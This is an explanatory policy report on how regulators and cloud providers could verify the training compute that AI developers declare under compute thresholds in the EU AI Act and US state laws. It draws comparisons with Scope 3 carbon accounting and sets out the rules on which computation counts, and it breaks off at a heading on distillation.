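# Verifying Training Compute When the Developer Rents the Hardware

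## Who knows how much computation a training run used

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Several laws cover models whose training compute is above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The company that trains the model (the developer) must then do things like notify a regulator, test the model for serious risks or publish a safety plan. The developer also has to work out the figure. But many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, a company that operates AI chips and charges customers for time on them, so part of the evidence for the figure is in the provider's records.

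### From chips to a count

The unit of training compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the parameters slightly each time. Training a leading model takes at least 10^25 operations in total.

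A FLOP count measures the total computation done, while chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the relationship with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

In practice no training job runs flat out. Chips wait for data to move through memory, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves on average, and *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. The total is then a product of four numbers:

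training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, illustrates the hardware-based estimate. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would have performed about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passed the main EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 18. Erben and colleagues estimate that the full training run used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take such a cluster 71 days.

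The total can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data, without information about the hardware. This architecture-based estimate assumes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes in training.

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip allocated to one customer for one hour. At 40% utilisation, a training run needs about 7 million H100 chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP.

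### Why laws count operations, and where they draw the line

Regulators would like to measure risk, but nobody can do that before a model exists, so they use training compute as a stand-in. Heim and Koessler defend this choice by arguing that more compute tends to produce more capable models, a regularity known as scaling laws, and that more capable models can do more damage. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts. They gain little by using less of it to evade a threshold, because the model gets worse. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies.

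Training compute is a crude proxy for capability. Algorithms improve, so each year the same capability takes fewer operations to reach. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning, one of the most common of these improvements, usually uses about 1% as much compute as the main run. Newer models also gain a good deal from computation done while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and that this examination should determine the safety measures.

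Another advantage they list is that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Erben and colleagues repeat the point but qualify it with "potentially". How far this holds for rented chips is much less settled than the other advantages on the list.

Four thresholds matter at the end of 2026:

| Rule | Threshold | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
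| European Commission guidelines under the EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator that a model is "general-purpose" | Developers that place such models on the EU market | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | Developers of those models | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, such a model; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
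| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Large developers of such models | January 2027 |

The 10^23 figure is the least firmly established of the four, because it comes from guidelines of July 2025 rather than the Act, and the Commission's draft had proposed 10^22 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A thousand H100s reach 10^23 in about three days. The developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

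At 10^25, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (broadly, risks of large-scale harm across the EU), report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the notification to include the information that demonstrates this. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified. The chapter on general-purpose models places all these duties on the developer and gives the cloud provider no duties.

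The two weeks can start before training does, so the first figure a regulator sees may well be a forecast. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows that it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because committing that much money to chips takes planning. They propose that the notification state the planned duration, the type and number of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic dimensions of the model.

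California's law requires developers above the threshold to publish a report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The largest of them must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's text, though it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A 2023 federal executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used the 10^26 threshold.

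The EU rules were binding before they were enforceable. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The unit that does this work has 36 people, so it will have to take most declared figures on trust or find somebody else to check them.

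### Whether 10^25 will stay

The EU threshold dates from negotiations in 2023, when very few models came near it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26. They argued that 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

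There is also a respectable argument for lowering the threshold. If algorithms keep improving, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability should fall. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or every model above some level of danger. Erben and colleagues reasonably call this a policy question they can't settle.

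The Commission could change the threshold without new legislation, because Article 51 empowers it to do so by delegated act. It planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a leaked internal note. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package but left the threshold at 10^25, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of 30 July 2026 shows.

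The level of the threshold matters to anyone checking a figure mainly because it determines which developers are close to it. Llama 3.1 405B, at four times the EU threshold, is over it on any reasonable assumption about utilisation, but would be clearly under a threshold of 10^26. Models within a factor of two or three of the threshold are hard to classify, because the result can depend on a number that only the developer has.

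### Who rents from whom

Records of a developer's computation can be scattered across companies. In October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would get access to up to one million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. In the same announcement, it described Amazon as its primary training partner and said that it used Nvidia's chips too. Each cloud provider bills only for the chips it rents out, so calculating Anthropic's total computation takes records from more than one company. The chip-hours in those records can't simply be added together, because each kind of chip has a different peak speed.

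OpenAI's position is similar. In November 2025 it signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services, on top of contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe builds the data centre and Oracle, the cloud provider, operates the chips that OpenAI uses. Crusoe, as the landlord, may know how much electricity the building draws, but it has no particular reason to know who ran what.

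Google DeepMind, by contrast, trains the Gemini models on Google's own TPUs in Google's own data centres. Because the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same group, the usage records should be easy to obtain. However, an outsider who asks Google's cloud operation to confirm Google DeepMind's figure would not be getting confirmation from an independent party.

Google and Amazon each supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete directly with it by developing their own models. A developer in that position has good reason not to tell its cloud provider how large its next model is or how efficiently it trains.

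### What each side can see

The developer knows the size of the model, the amount of training data, the number format and the utilisation it achieved. The cloud provider knows which chips it allocated, for how many hours, and what it charged. It may also hold some technical data about the workload, but normally nothing that shows what the customer was computing.

Suppose a cloud provider's records show 7 million H100 chip-hours for one customer, about 3,200 chips for three months. At 20% utilisation that comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. At 60% it comes to 1.5 × 10^25, comfortably over. The bill is the same in both cases. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's peak speed, both results double. And all of this assumes that every hour went into a single model, when some of the chips may have been running abandoned experiments or answering users' questions.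 (Whether experiments count towards the total is a matter for the counting rules.)

The bill does set an upper limit on how much computation the developer could have used. Even at 100% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100 chip-hours with 16-bit numbers, or about 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A developer whose complete set of bills totals less than the relevant figure has shown that it did not reach 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s. If the total is higher, the bills alone rarely show whether it did.

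A developer that rents chips can still measure how much computation a training run used. It runs its own software on the chips, and that software can record when each job starts and stops, how many chips it uses and how many tokens it processes per second, which is enough to calculate utilisation. Companies that spend so much on chips already watch these numbers closely. The exceptions are cases where the developer has no control over the hardware, for example when it pays for the output of another company's model and trains on that output. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based estimate does not work in such cases, if the law counts the computation used to generate the output at all.

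The harder problem is that nobody outside the company can confirm the developer's logs. The developer controls the systems that store them, so it could edit them or leave out the logs of a training phase. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, so that a mismatch reveals errors. This should catch honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a careful liar because the same company supplies the inputs to both estimates. If it halved both the utilisation and the amount of data it reported, the two estimates would still agree. Records from the cloud provider would establish the chips and hours used, which would make lying harder, but the developer could still misreport utilisation within its usual range, the top of which is three times the bottom. Erben and colleagues also found it unclear whether the AI Office has the legal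 authority to demand data from cloud providers, so it might not be able to obtain those records.

### Two ways for the figure to fail

A developer may understate a model's training compute when it notifies the regulator of the model or documents it as falling below a threshold. It may be lying, or it may have forgotten the chip-hours from a second cloud provider, used the peak speed for the wrong number format, or left out a training phase that the law counts. In each case the checker can start with a named model, a company responsible for it, dates, and a declared figure to compare with bills and logs.

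A developer may also leave a run undeclared, in which case the regulator has no figure to test and may not know that the model exists. The regulator can't request better logs without knowing which developer to ask, so it has to start from outside evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud providers' checks on who their large customers are, a register of big computing clusters, models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and reports from employees. Renting makes some of this evidence easier to find, since a cloud provider at least knows that it has a large customer. But renting also makes it easier to hide a run by splitting the work among several providers, for example by training specialised versions of a model separately and merging them afterwards. The amount of computing each provider sees may then look unremarkable.

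## How carbon accounting handles figures that suppliers hold

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have much the same problem as a developer that rents chips, because they are responsible for figures that their suppliers measure. The usual rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profit groups that has written emissions standards since the late 1990s.

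The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products, in 15 categories, including purchased goods and employees' commuting. When a developer rents chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the emissions from powering them count as Scope 2 for AWS and Scope 3 for the developer.

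Companies can work out Scopes 1 and 2 mostly from their own meters and bills, but for Scope 3 they depend on data from others. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011) warns that companies will have less influence over how suppliers collect data, know less about where the data come from, and need more assumptions. It accepts the higher uncertainty as long as the result is good enough for the company's goals and the report's readers.

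### One purchase, four answers

The GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2013) gives formulas for four methods of calculating emissions from purchased goods and services. All four multiply a quantity by an emission factor, which is the emissions per unit of that quantity. The methods differ in the quantity they measure and in whose emission factor they use.

Suppose a bicycle maker buys 10,000 kg of aluminium tube for $50,000. The table applies each method to that purchase, with invented numbers. Emissions are in CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent), which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

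| Method | Formula | Calculation (kg CO2e) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-specific | Quantity × the supplier's own factor for the product | 10,000 × 6 | 60 tonnes |
| Hybrid | Supplier's Scope 1 and 2 emissions for the order + its waste × a waste factor + quantity × an average factor for everything further upstream | 15,000 + (2,000 × 0.5) + (10,000 × 7) | 86 tonnes |
| Average-data | Quantity × an industry-average factor | 10,000 × 10 | 100 tonnes |
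| Spend-based | Money spent × an average factor per dollar | 50,000 × 2.5 | 125 tonnes |

A company repeats the calculation for each purchase and adds up the results. In a fuller hybrid method, the supplier lists its raw materials and how far they travelled, and the buyer applies a separate factor to each.

The same aluminium comes out at 60 or 125 tonnes depending on the method, so the bicycle maker could halve the emissions it reports for the metal by switching methods, with no change at the smelter. If the supplier raised its price by 20%, the spend-based figure would rise to 150 tonnes for the same metal. Spend-based factors come from economic models that divide a country's emissions among its industries according to flows of money. For example, the GHG Protocol gives a factor of 1,520 tonnes per $1 million of revenue for paper mills, which is the same whether the paper is expensive or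 cheap.

The company chooses the method, using a decision tree. It first roughly screens its purchases. For a minor purchase, it can use an average emission factor, per kilogram if it knows the quantity and per dollar if it doesn't. For a major purchase, it asks the supplier for an emissions figure for the whole product or, failing that, for the supplier's own Scope 1 and 2 emissions from making it. If the supplier can provide neither, the company uses averages. At each step the data must be good enough "to meet the business goals", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

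The GHG Protocol cautions that a supplier's own figure may be less accurate than an industry average. Suppliers rarely measure emissions for each product, so they have to divide a total among everything they make, and they can divide it wrongly. The Scope 3 standard therefore ranks supplier data by level of detail, from the product itself through the production line, facility and business unit to the whole corporation. A company-wide average may be fine for a supplier that makes one thing, but it is of little use to a customer if the supplier runs both a steelworks and a consultancy.

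### Grading the data and disclosing where they came from

The standard distinguishes primary data, which come from the specific activity in the company's supply chain, from secondary data such as industry averages. It also has five indicators of data quality, which cover whether the data match the activity in technology, time and place, and whether they are complete and reliable. An example in the standard grades data on each indicator from "very good" to "poor".

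The reliability grades are the most useful for training compute. Verified measurements are rated "very good". Unverified measurements are "good", as are verified data based partly on assumptions. Unverified data based partly on assumptions are "fair", as is an estimate by a qualified expert, and any other estimate is "poor". A developer's unverified log of its own utilisation would therefore be rated "good", which seems generous for a figure that decides whether a law applies. The scale suits reporters who want to be accurate but may make mistakes. It gives no extra weight to verification when the reporter gains from a wrong answer.

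A company that follows the standard doesn't have to grade its data, but for each Scope 3 category it must describe its data sources, methods and data quality, and state what percentage of the emissions it calculated with data from suppliers or other partners. Readers can then see whether a total comes mostly from suppliers' records or from averages. A developer reporting training compute could likewise state what share of its chip-hours it took from cloud bills and what share it estimated.

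The percentage can mislead because a supplier's figure may itself consist largely of averages. The GHG Protocol therefore recommends asking suppliers how much of their emission factor is based on primary data. Only 6% of companies use supplier-specific emission factors, according to a figure from the Science Based Targets initiative (which validates corporate climate targets) cited in *Improving Scope 3 data quality*, a blog post by the software vendor Minimum. The post adds that suppliers often derive these factors from their own operational emissions plus estimates for everything upstream.

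### The same emissions in several reports

The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in many companies' reports. The emissions of a gas-fired power station are Scope 1 for its operator, Scope 2 for a cloud provider that buys the electricity and Scope 3 for the cloud provider's customers. The GHG Protocol defines Scopes 1 and 2 so that no two companies count the same emissions in the same scope, but it allows this overlap within Scope 3. If a haulier carries goods from a manufacturer to a retailer, the manufacturer and retailer can both count the lorry's emissions because both have some influence over them. Under the Protocol, nobody should add up Scope 3 figures across companies to get a regional total, and companies should acknowledge the overlap when they claim reductions.

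This tolerance would be a problem for training compute, because a developer that uses several cloud providers has to add their records together. Suppose one cloud provider rents chips from another and re-lets them to the developer. Both companies then record the same chip-hours, and adding the records without checking for overlap counts those hours twice.

### What cloud providers already tell their customers

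Cloud computing is the closest case, since the suppliers are the same companies and the customers include AI developers. AWS and Google Cloud give customers monthly estimates of the emissions from their cloud use, and Microsoft offers a comparable report for Azure. In October 2025, AWS added Scope 3 emissions, such as those from manufacturing servers, to its estimates, with data going back to January 2022 (AWS, 2025).

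A cloud provider's customers share machines, buildings and cooling, so the provider can't meter each customer's emissions and has to divide a total among them. Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025) describes three steps. AWS first divides the emissions of a cluster (usually a region, such as Frankfurt) among types of server rack, according to each type's planned power draw. It then adds a monthly share of the emissions from manufacturing the racks. Finally, it divides each rack type's emissions among the cloud services that use it, and each service's emissions among customer accounts.

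Suppose a cluster emits 1,000 tonnes in a month and its AI racks account for 40% of planned power draw. Those racks are assigned 400 tonnes, plus 100 tonnes for their manufacture. A customer responsible for 30% of the racks' usage is then assigned 30% of the 500 tonnes, or 150 tonnes. But AWS uses planned power draw to reserve electricity for a rack, and actual consumption may differ. If the AI racks drew half of the cluster's power, the customer's share should have been 180 tonnes.

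Google measures more at the first step, recording each machine's power use every hour, according to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*. It divides the power a machine uses for work among the internal services running on it in proportion to their processor use, and divides idle power according to the computing resources each service has reserved. Google then divides each service's emissions among the products it sells in proportion to usage and list price, and then among customers by usage. AWS allocates emissions by revenue, before discounts, only for services that have no racks of their own.

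| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for dividing power among machines | Planned power draw by rack type | Hourly readings for each machine |
| Basis for dividing emissions among customers | Usage, or adjusted revenue for services without their own racks | Usage and list price |
| Period for spreading servers' manufacturing emissions | 6 years | 4 years |
| Period for data centre buildings | 50 years | 20 years |
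| Main omissions | Disposal of equipment and buildings; offices, warehouses and vehicles | Disposal of equipment and buildings; network equipment outside data centres; products it can't match to an internal service |
| Independent checks | Auditors check Amazon's annual footprint; monthly customer figures come out before that | Auditors check Google's annual footprint, but not the customer reports |

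These choices substantially change the result. If manufacturing a server emits 6 tonnes, AWS assigns its customers 1 tonne a year for six years, while Google assigns its customers 1.5 tonnes a year for four. Both providers chose the period to match their financial accounts, and Google notes that its equipment lasts well beyond four years. A customer who moved the same work from one provider to the other would see its Scope 3 figure change even if actual emissions stayed the same.

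AWS's figures for server manufacturing also show how averages end up in supplier data. For each server component, AWS prefers a detailed analysis of how the manufacturer makes it. Otherwise, it extrapolates from similar components, uses an average for the category or, as a last resort, multiplies the component's cost by an economy-wide emissions factor. So a customer that reports the AWS figure as supplier data is partly reporting a spend-based estimate.

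Much of this allocation is unnecessary for training compute, because counting operations doesn't require dividing a building or a cooling plant among customers. Some of it would also make the count wrong. AWS and Google both allocate all of their cloud emissions, including those from idle machines, but an idle chip performs no training operations. The underlying usage records are still useful. To produce carbon reports, a cloud provider has to record how much each account used each type of machine, where and when. A count of chip-hours would start from the same records, and the carbon reports show that cloud providers can process them every month for all their customers.

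### How wrong the suppliers' figures have been

The release notes of these tools offer some evidence of their accuracy, since they record the cloud providers' later corrections. In July 2025, AWS announced that it had overestimated emissions by about 29% in its Frankfurt region and about 6% in its Paris region. The error affected the location-based figures, which use the average emissions of the local grid and ignore any renewable electricity the company has bought. AWS attributed the error to the unusual structure of the two regions, which needed their own calculation logic.

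AWS and Google Cloud later made more corrections. According to AWS's *CCFT Release Notes* for April 2026, AWS had recalculated emissions for all of 2025, replacing estimates of electricity use with utility invoices, and had fixed three data-quality problems with effects going back to January 2022. It expected most customers to see no significant change. In February 2026, Google Cloud began assigning emissions from running AI models to the cloud services responsible for them. Customers' earlier reports had omitted these emissions because Google Cloud had left them unallocated.

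These cases show that a competent supplier with no obvious reason to exaggerate can be off by more than a quarter. They don't indicate how common such errors are, because the companies found and published these ones themselves. The customers in Frankfurt could hardly have noticed the mistake, because AWS held the data needed to find it.

Some of the revisions occur because the figures are published early. AWS now publishes each month's figures about three weeks after the month ends, before the utility invoices arrive, and promises to replace the estimates with invoiced data by June of the following year. Chip-hours should need less correction, because the cloud provider meters them itself and its revenue depends on them. Customers also check their bills, and they have much more reason to do so than to audit their carbon reports. A developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a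 training run would complain about being charged for 29% too many hours.

### What the law requires in 2026

Scope 3 reporting began as a voluntary exercise and is becoming a legal duty in some places, though some requirements have been scaled back. California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report all three scopes of emissions. Scope 3 reports start in 2027, according to the blog of Certainty Software, a vendor. The same blog reports that the EU has narrowed its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to companies with more than 1,000 staff and €450 million in annual sales, about 5,000 in all. The EU has also limited what those companies may demand from small suppliers, after complaints that they were passing the paperwork on to firms the law was not meant to cover.

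A similar limit in AI law would do little for the largest cloud providers, which are among the world's biggest companies. It might matter for a small specialist that rents out a few thousand chips. A training run on that many H100s can pass the EU threshold within months, so a regulator couldn't safely exempt cloud providers just because they have few employees.

Elsewhere the trend is towards more reporting. According to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted or plan to adopt IFRS S2, an international disclosure standard that relies on the protocol's rules for measuring emissions. Under the same plan, the GHG Protocol is revising those rules and merging its corporate standards, including the one for Scope 3, into a single document with the International Organization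 for Standardization. It expects to publish a draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text in late 2028.

An early version of the Scope 3 changes is already public. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) contains draft proposals from a working group of 65 members, all of which may still change. Companies would have to:

- report at least 95% of the Scope 3 emissions that the standard requires, and estimate the total to show that they have left out no more than 5%
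- split their emissions by type of data, so that spend-based estimates no longer disappear into the total
- state whether a third party has verified all, some or none of the figures, if they have any of them verified
- stop dividing a supplier's company-wide emissions among its products unless the supplier's operations are fairly uniform.

In the group, 80% supported the second proposal and 91% supported the fourth. The group had also considered scoring data quality with numbers and reserving the top class of data for verified figures. It rejected the restriction on the top class because that would have required an additional class. Companies that can't or don't want to split their emissions may be able to label them "unclassified", which would weaken the requirement considerably. The GHG Protocol defends this option as a way to ease concerns about feasibility. A regulator of AI has less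 need for such an option, because the developers near a compute threshold are few, rich and technically able.

### Where training compute is easier to count

A manufacturer may buy from thousands of suppliers. The GHG Protocol's guidance gives the example of an electronics company that buys more than 1,000 components and raw materials and gives up on asking every supplier for its figures. A developer that trains a large model can ask all of its cloud providers, because it rents from only a handful, under contracts big enough that somebody on each side knows them in detail.

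The supply chain for rented compute is also shorter. To state the emissions of a kilogram of aluminium, a smelter needs data from its power company and from the mine, which has suppliers of its own. A cloud provider can state how many chip-hours a customer used without asking anyone else, unless it sublets another company's chips. The chips' peak speed also limits how much computation those chip-hours could have provided, while the bicycle maker has no such upper limit for the emissions of its aluminium.

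A bicycle maker knows how many kilograms of material it bought, but its supplier is best placed to know the emissions per kilogram. When a developer rents chips, both sides know the number of chip-hours from the bill, and it is the developer who knows how many operations were performed per chip-hour. Carbon accounting treats better supplier data as the main way to improve a Scope 3 figure, but for training compute, even perfect data from every supplier would leave the threefold range in utilisation. The nearest equivalent in carbon accounting is the hybrid method, which here would combine chip-hours from the cloud provider with operations per chip-hour from the developer's own logs.

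### Where a threshold changes the problem

Emissions reports mostly serve to identify the largest sources and track trends, so a consistent error does limited harm. If a company overstates its emissions by 29% every year, its percentage reduction is still correct. But a compute threshold depends on the absolute number. A developer that calculated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with a 29% overestimate would have used only about 0.85 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold, and would have taken on legal duties that didn't apply to it. An underestimate could exempt a model that the law was meant to cover.

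Freedom to choose a method is harder to defend when a legal threshold applies. A company that can choose a method giving any figure between 60 and 125 tonnes can still produce an informative report if it explains its method and uses it consistently. But if the law set a threshold of 100 tonnes, the choice of method would decide whether the company crossed it. A compute threshold therefore needs a fixed order of methods and a rule for whether to estimate high or low when data are missing. The 5% that companies could leave out under the draft Scope 3 rules would also be too much for a model just under the threshold, though harmless for one far below it.

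Companies report emissions once a year, after the fact, and recalculate earlier years when better data arrive. But the EU requires developers to notify it within two weeks, possibly before training has begun, so they can't wait until the following June for final figures. A later correction could also change whether the law applied.

California's SB 253, as passed in 2023, allows for these uncertainties by ruling out penalties for Scope 3 misstatements that a company makes in good faith and with a reasonable basis. That is sensible when the figures come from thousands of suppliers the company doesn't know. A developer that misreports training compute has a weaker excuse, because the developer itself holds the least certain number in the calculation.

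Companies also have reasons to report low emissions, such as protecting their reputation or meeting a climate target, but a slightly lower figure helps them only slightly. With a compute threshold, a slightly lower figure can exempt a model that is just above it. The EU's rules on systemic risk use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have to hide three quarters of the computation to avoid those rules, and its cloud bills would probably expose the discrepancy. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 would only have to report a utilisation of 36% instead of 40%. Both values are ordinary, and the developer would not have to change the chip-hours on its bill.

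## Deciding which computation counts

A developer can also lower its compute figure by leaving out chip-hours, without changing utilisation. Suppose its cloud bills show 10 million H100 chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer says it spent 5 million hours training the released model, 1.5 million generating training data, 3 million on experiments and tests, and 0.5 million training a helper model that scored the main model's answers. If only the training and data generation count, the total is 0.94 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the helper model counts as well, the total is just over the threshold. All of this work could have run on the same chips and would look the same on the bill.

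### What the Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation) gives three examples of what this includes: pre-training, the long main phase in which the model learns from a very large body of data; fine-tuning, which adjusts the model afterwards with a smaller, selected set; and synthetic data generation, which uses an AI model to produce training examples.

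The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. A year later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave the same 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

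As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. That includes everything that directly changes the model's parameters, as well as generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer later discards some of it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the computation for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

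Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, including tokens the developer discards, can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected from 10 trillion that a 400-billion-parameter model generated. Generating all 10 trillion took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25. If the developer counted generation only for the tokens it kept, the total would be 6.8 × 10^24.

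The European Commission lets developers leave out the computation for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses)
- experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them, including failed attempts to generate useful data
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another
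- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The helper model in the opening example is a reward model, so its 0.5 million hours don't count and the developer stays under the threshold.

The exemption for public data exists because nobody may be able to tell such data from other material on the internet. It also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. The developer with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could publish its 10 trillion synthetic tokens and subtract 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its total, and the annex sets no date by which the data must be public. Publishing would give competitors valuable training data, but a developer close to the threshold might think it worthwhile.

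Discarded data can also be hard to distinguish from a failed experiment. The computation used to generate rejected answers counts if the developer trained on others from the same batch, but not if the whole experiment failed. A checker therefore needs to know what happened to each batch. Developers may be able to settle such cases by talking to the AI Office, which has relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

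All of this applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission uses a narrower definition that includes only computation directly contributing to parameter updates. The same model can therefore have two correct figures, in this case 6 × 10^24 for the lower threshold and 1.4 × 10^25 for the higher one. Under both definitions, each operation counts as one whatever its number format, so 8-bit operations count in full.

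### How the experts' rules differ

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had already tried to standardise the count in its May 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. Erben and colleagues used the brief as the starting point for their own rules. They agreed with much of it but thought it needed additions to cover "cumulative" computation and newer training methods.

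Erben and colleagues count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11, roughly 500 times less. The games suited the system's level of play at the time and would have been of little use for training another model. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search, which made up nearly all the computation.

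They would leave out the computation used to generate ordinary synthetic data, because any developer could reuse the data, much like text written by people, and because they don't want the count to favour companies that buy such data over companies that generate their own. They concede that the Act's recital names synthetic data generation. Given that wording, the European Commission could hardly have adopted their approach. The model counted at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU rules would be counted at 6 × 10^24 under theirs.

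The two sets of rules also differ when a developer builds a model out of existing ones. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts, a model that activates only some of its parts for each token. The Commission would add up the components' compute and count 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way, and that regulators might then have to count the sum instead.

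The Commission's approach seems better for a threshold that serves as a first filter. A developer can contest the classification if the count overstates its model's capabilities, but if the count is too low, the regulator may never look at the model.

| Work | Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the released model, including fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Job logs with chip types, numbers and hours |
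| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Doesn't count if other models could use the data | Logs of the generating model, including rejected output |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Proof that the data are public |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Separate logs for parent and student |
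| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the two models train each other | Separate logs for each model |
| Combining trained models | Sum of all components | Largest component for a mixture-of-experts; for merged models, shared base once plus the unique training of each | Training history of every component |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count | Evidence that nothing from them went into the released model |
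| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | No specific rule | How the developer measured utilisation |

### The dispute over distillation

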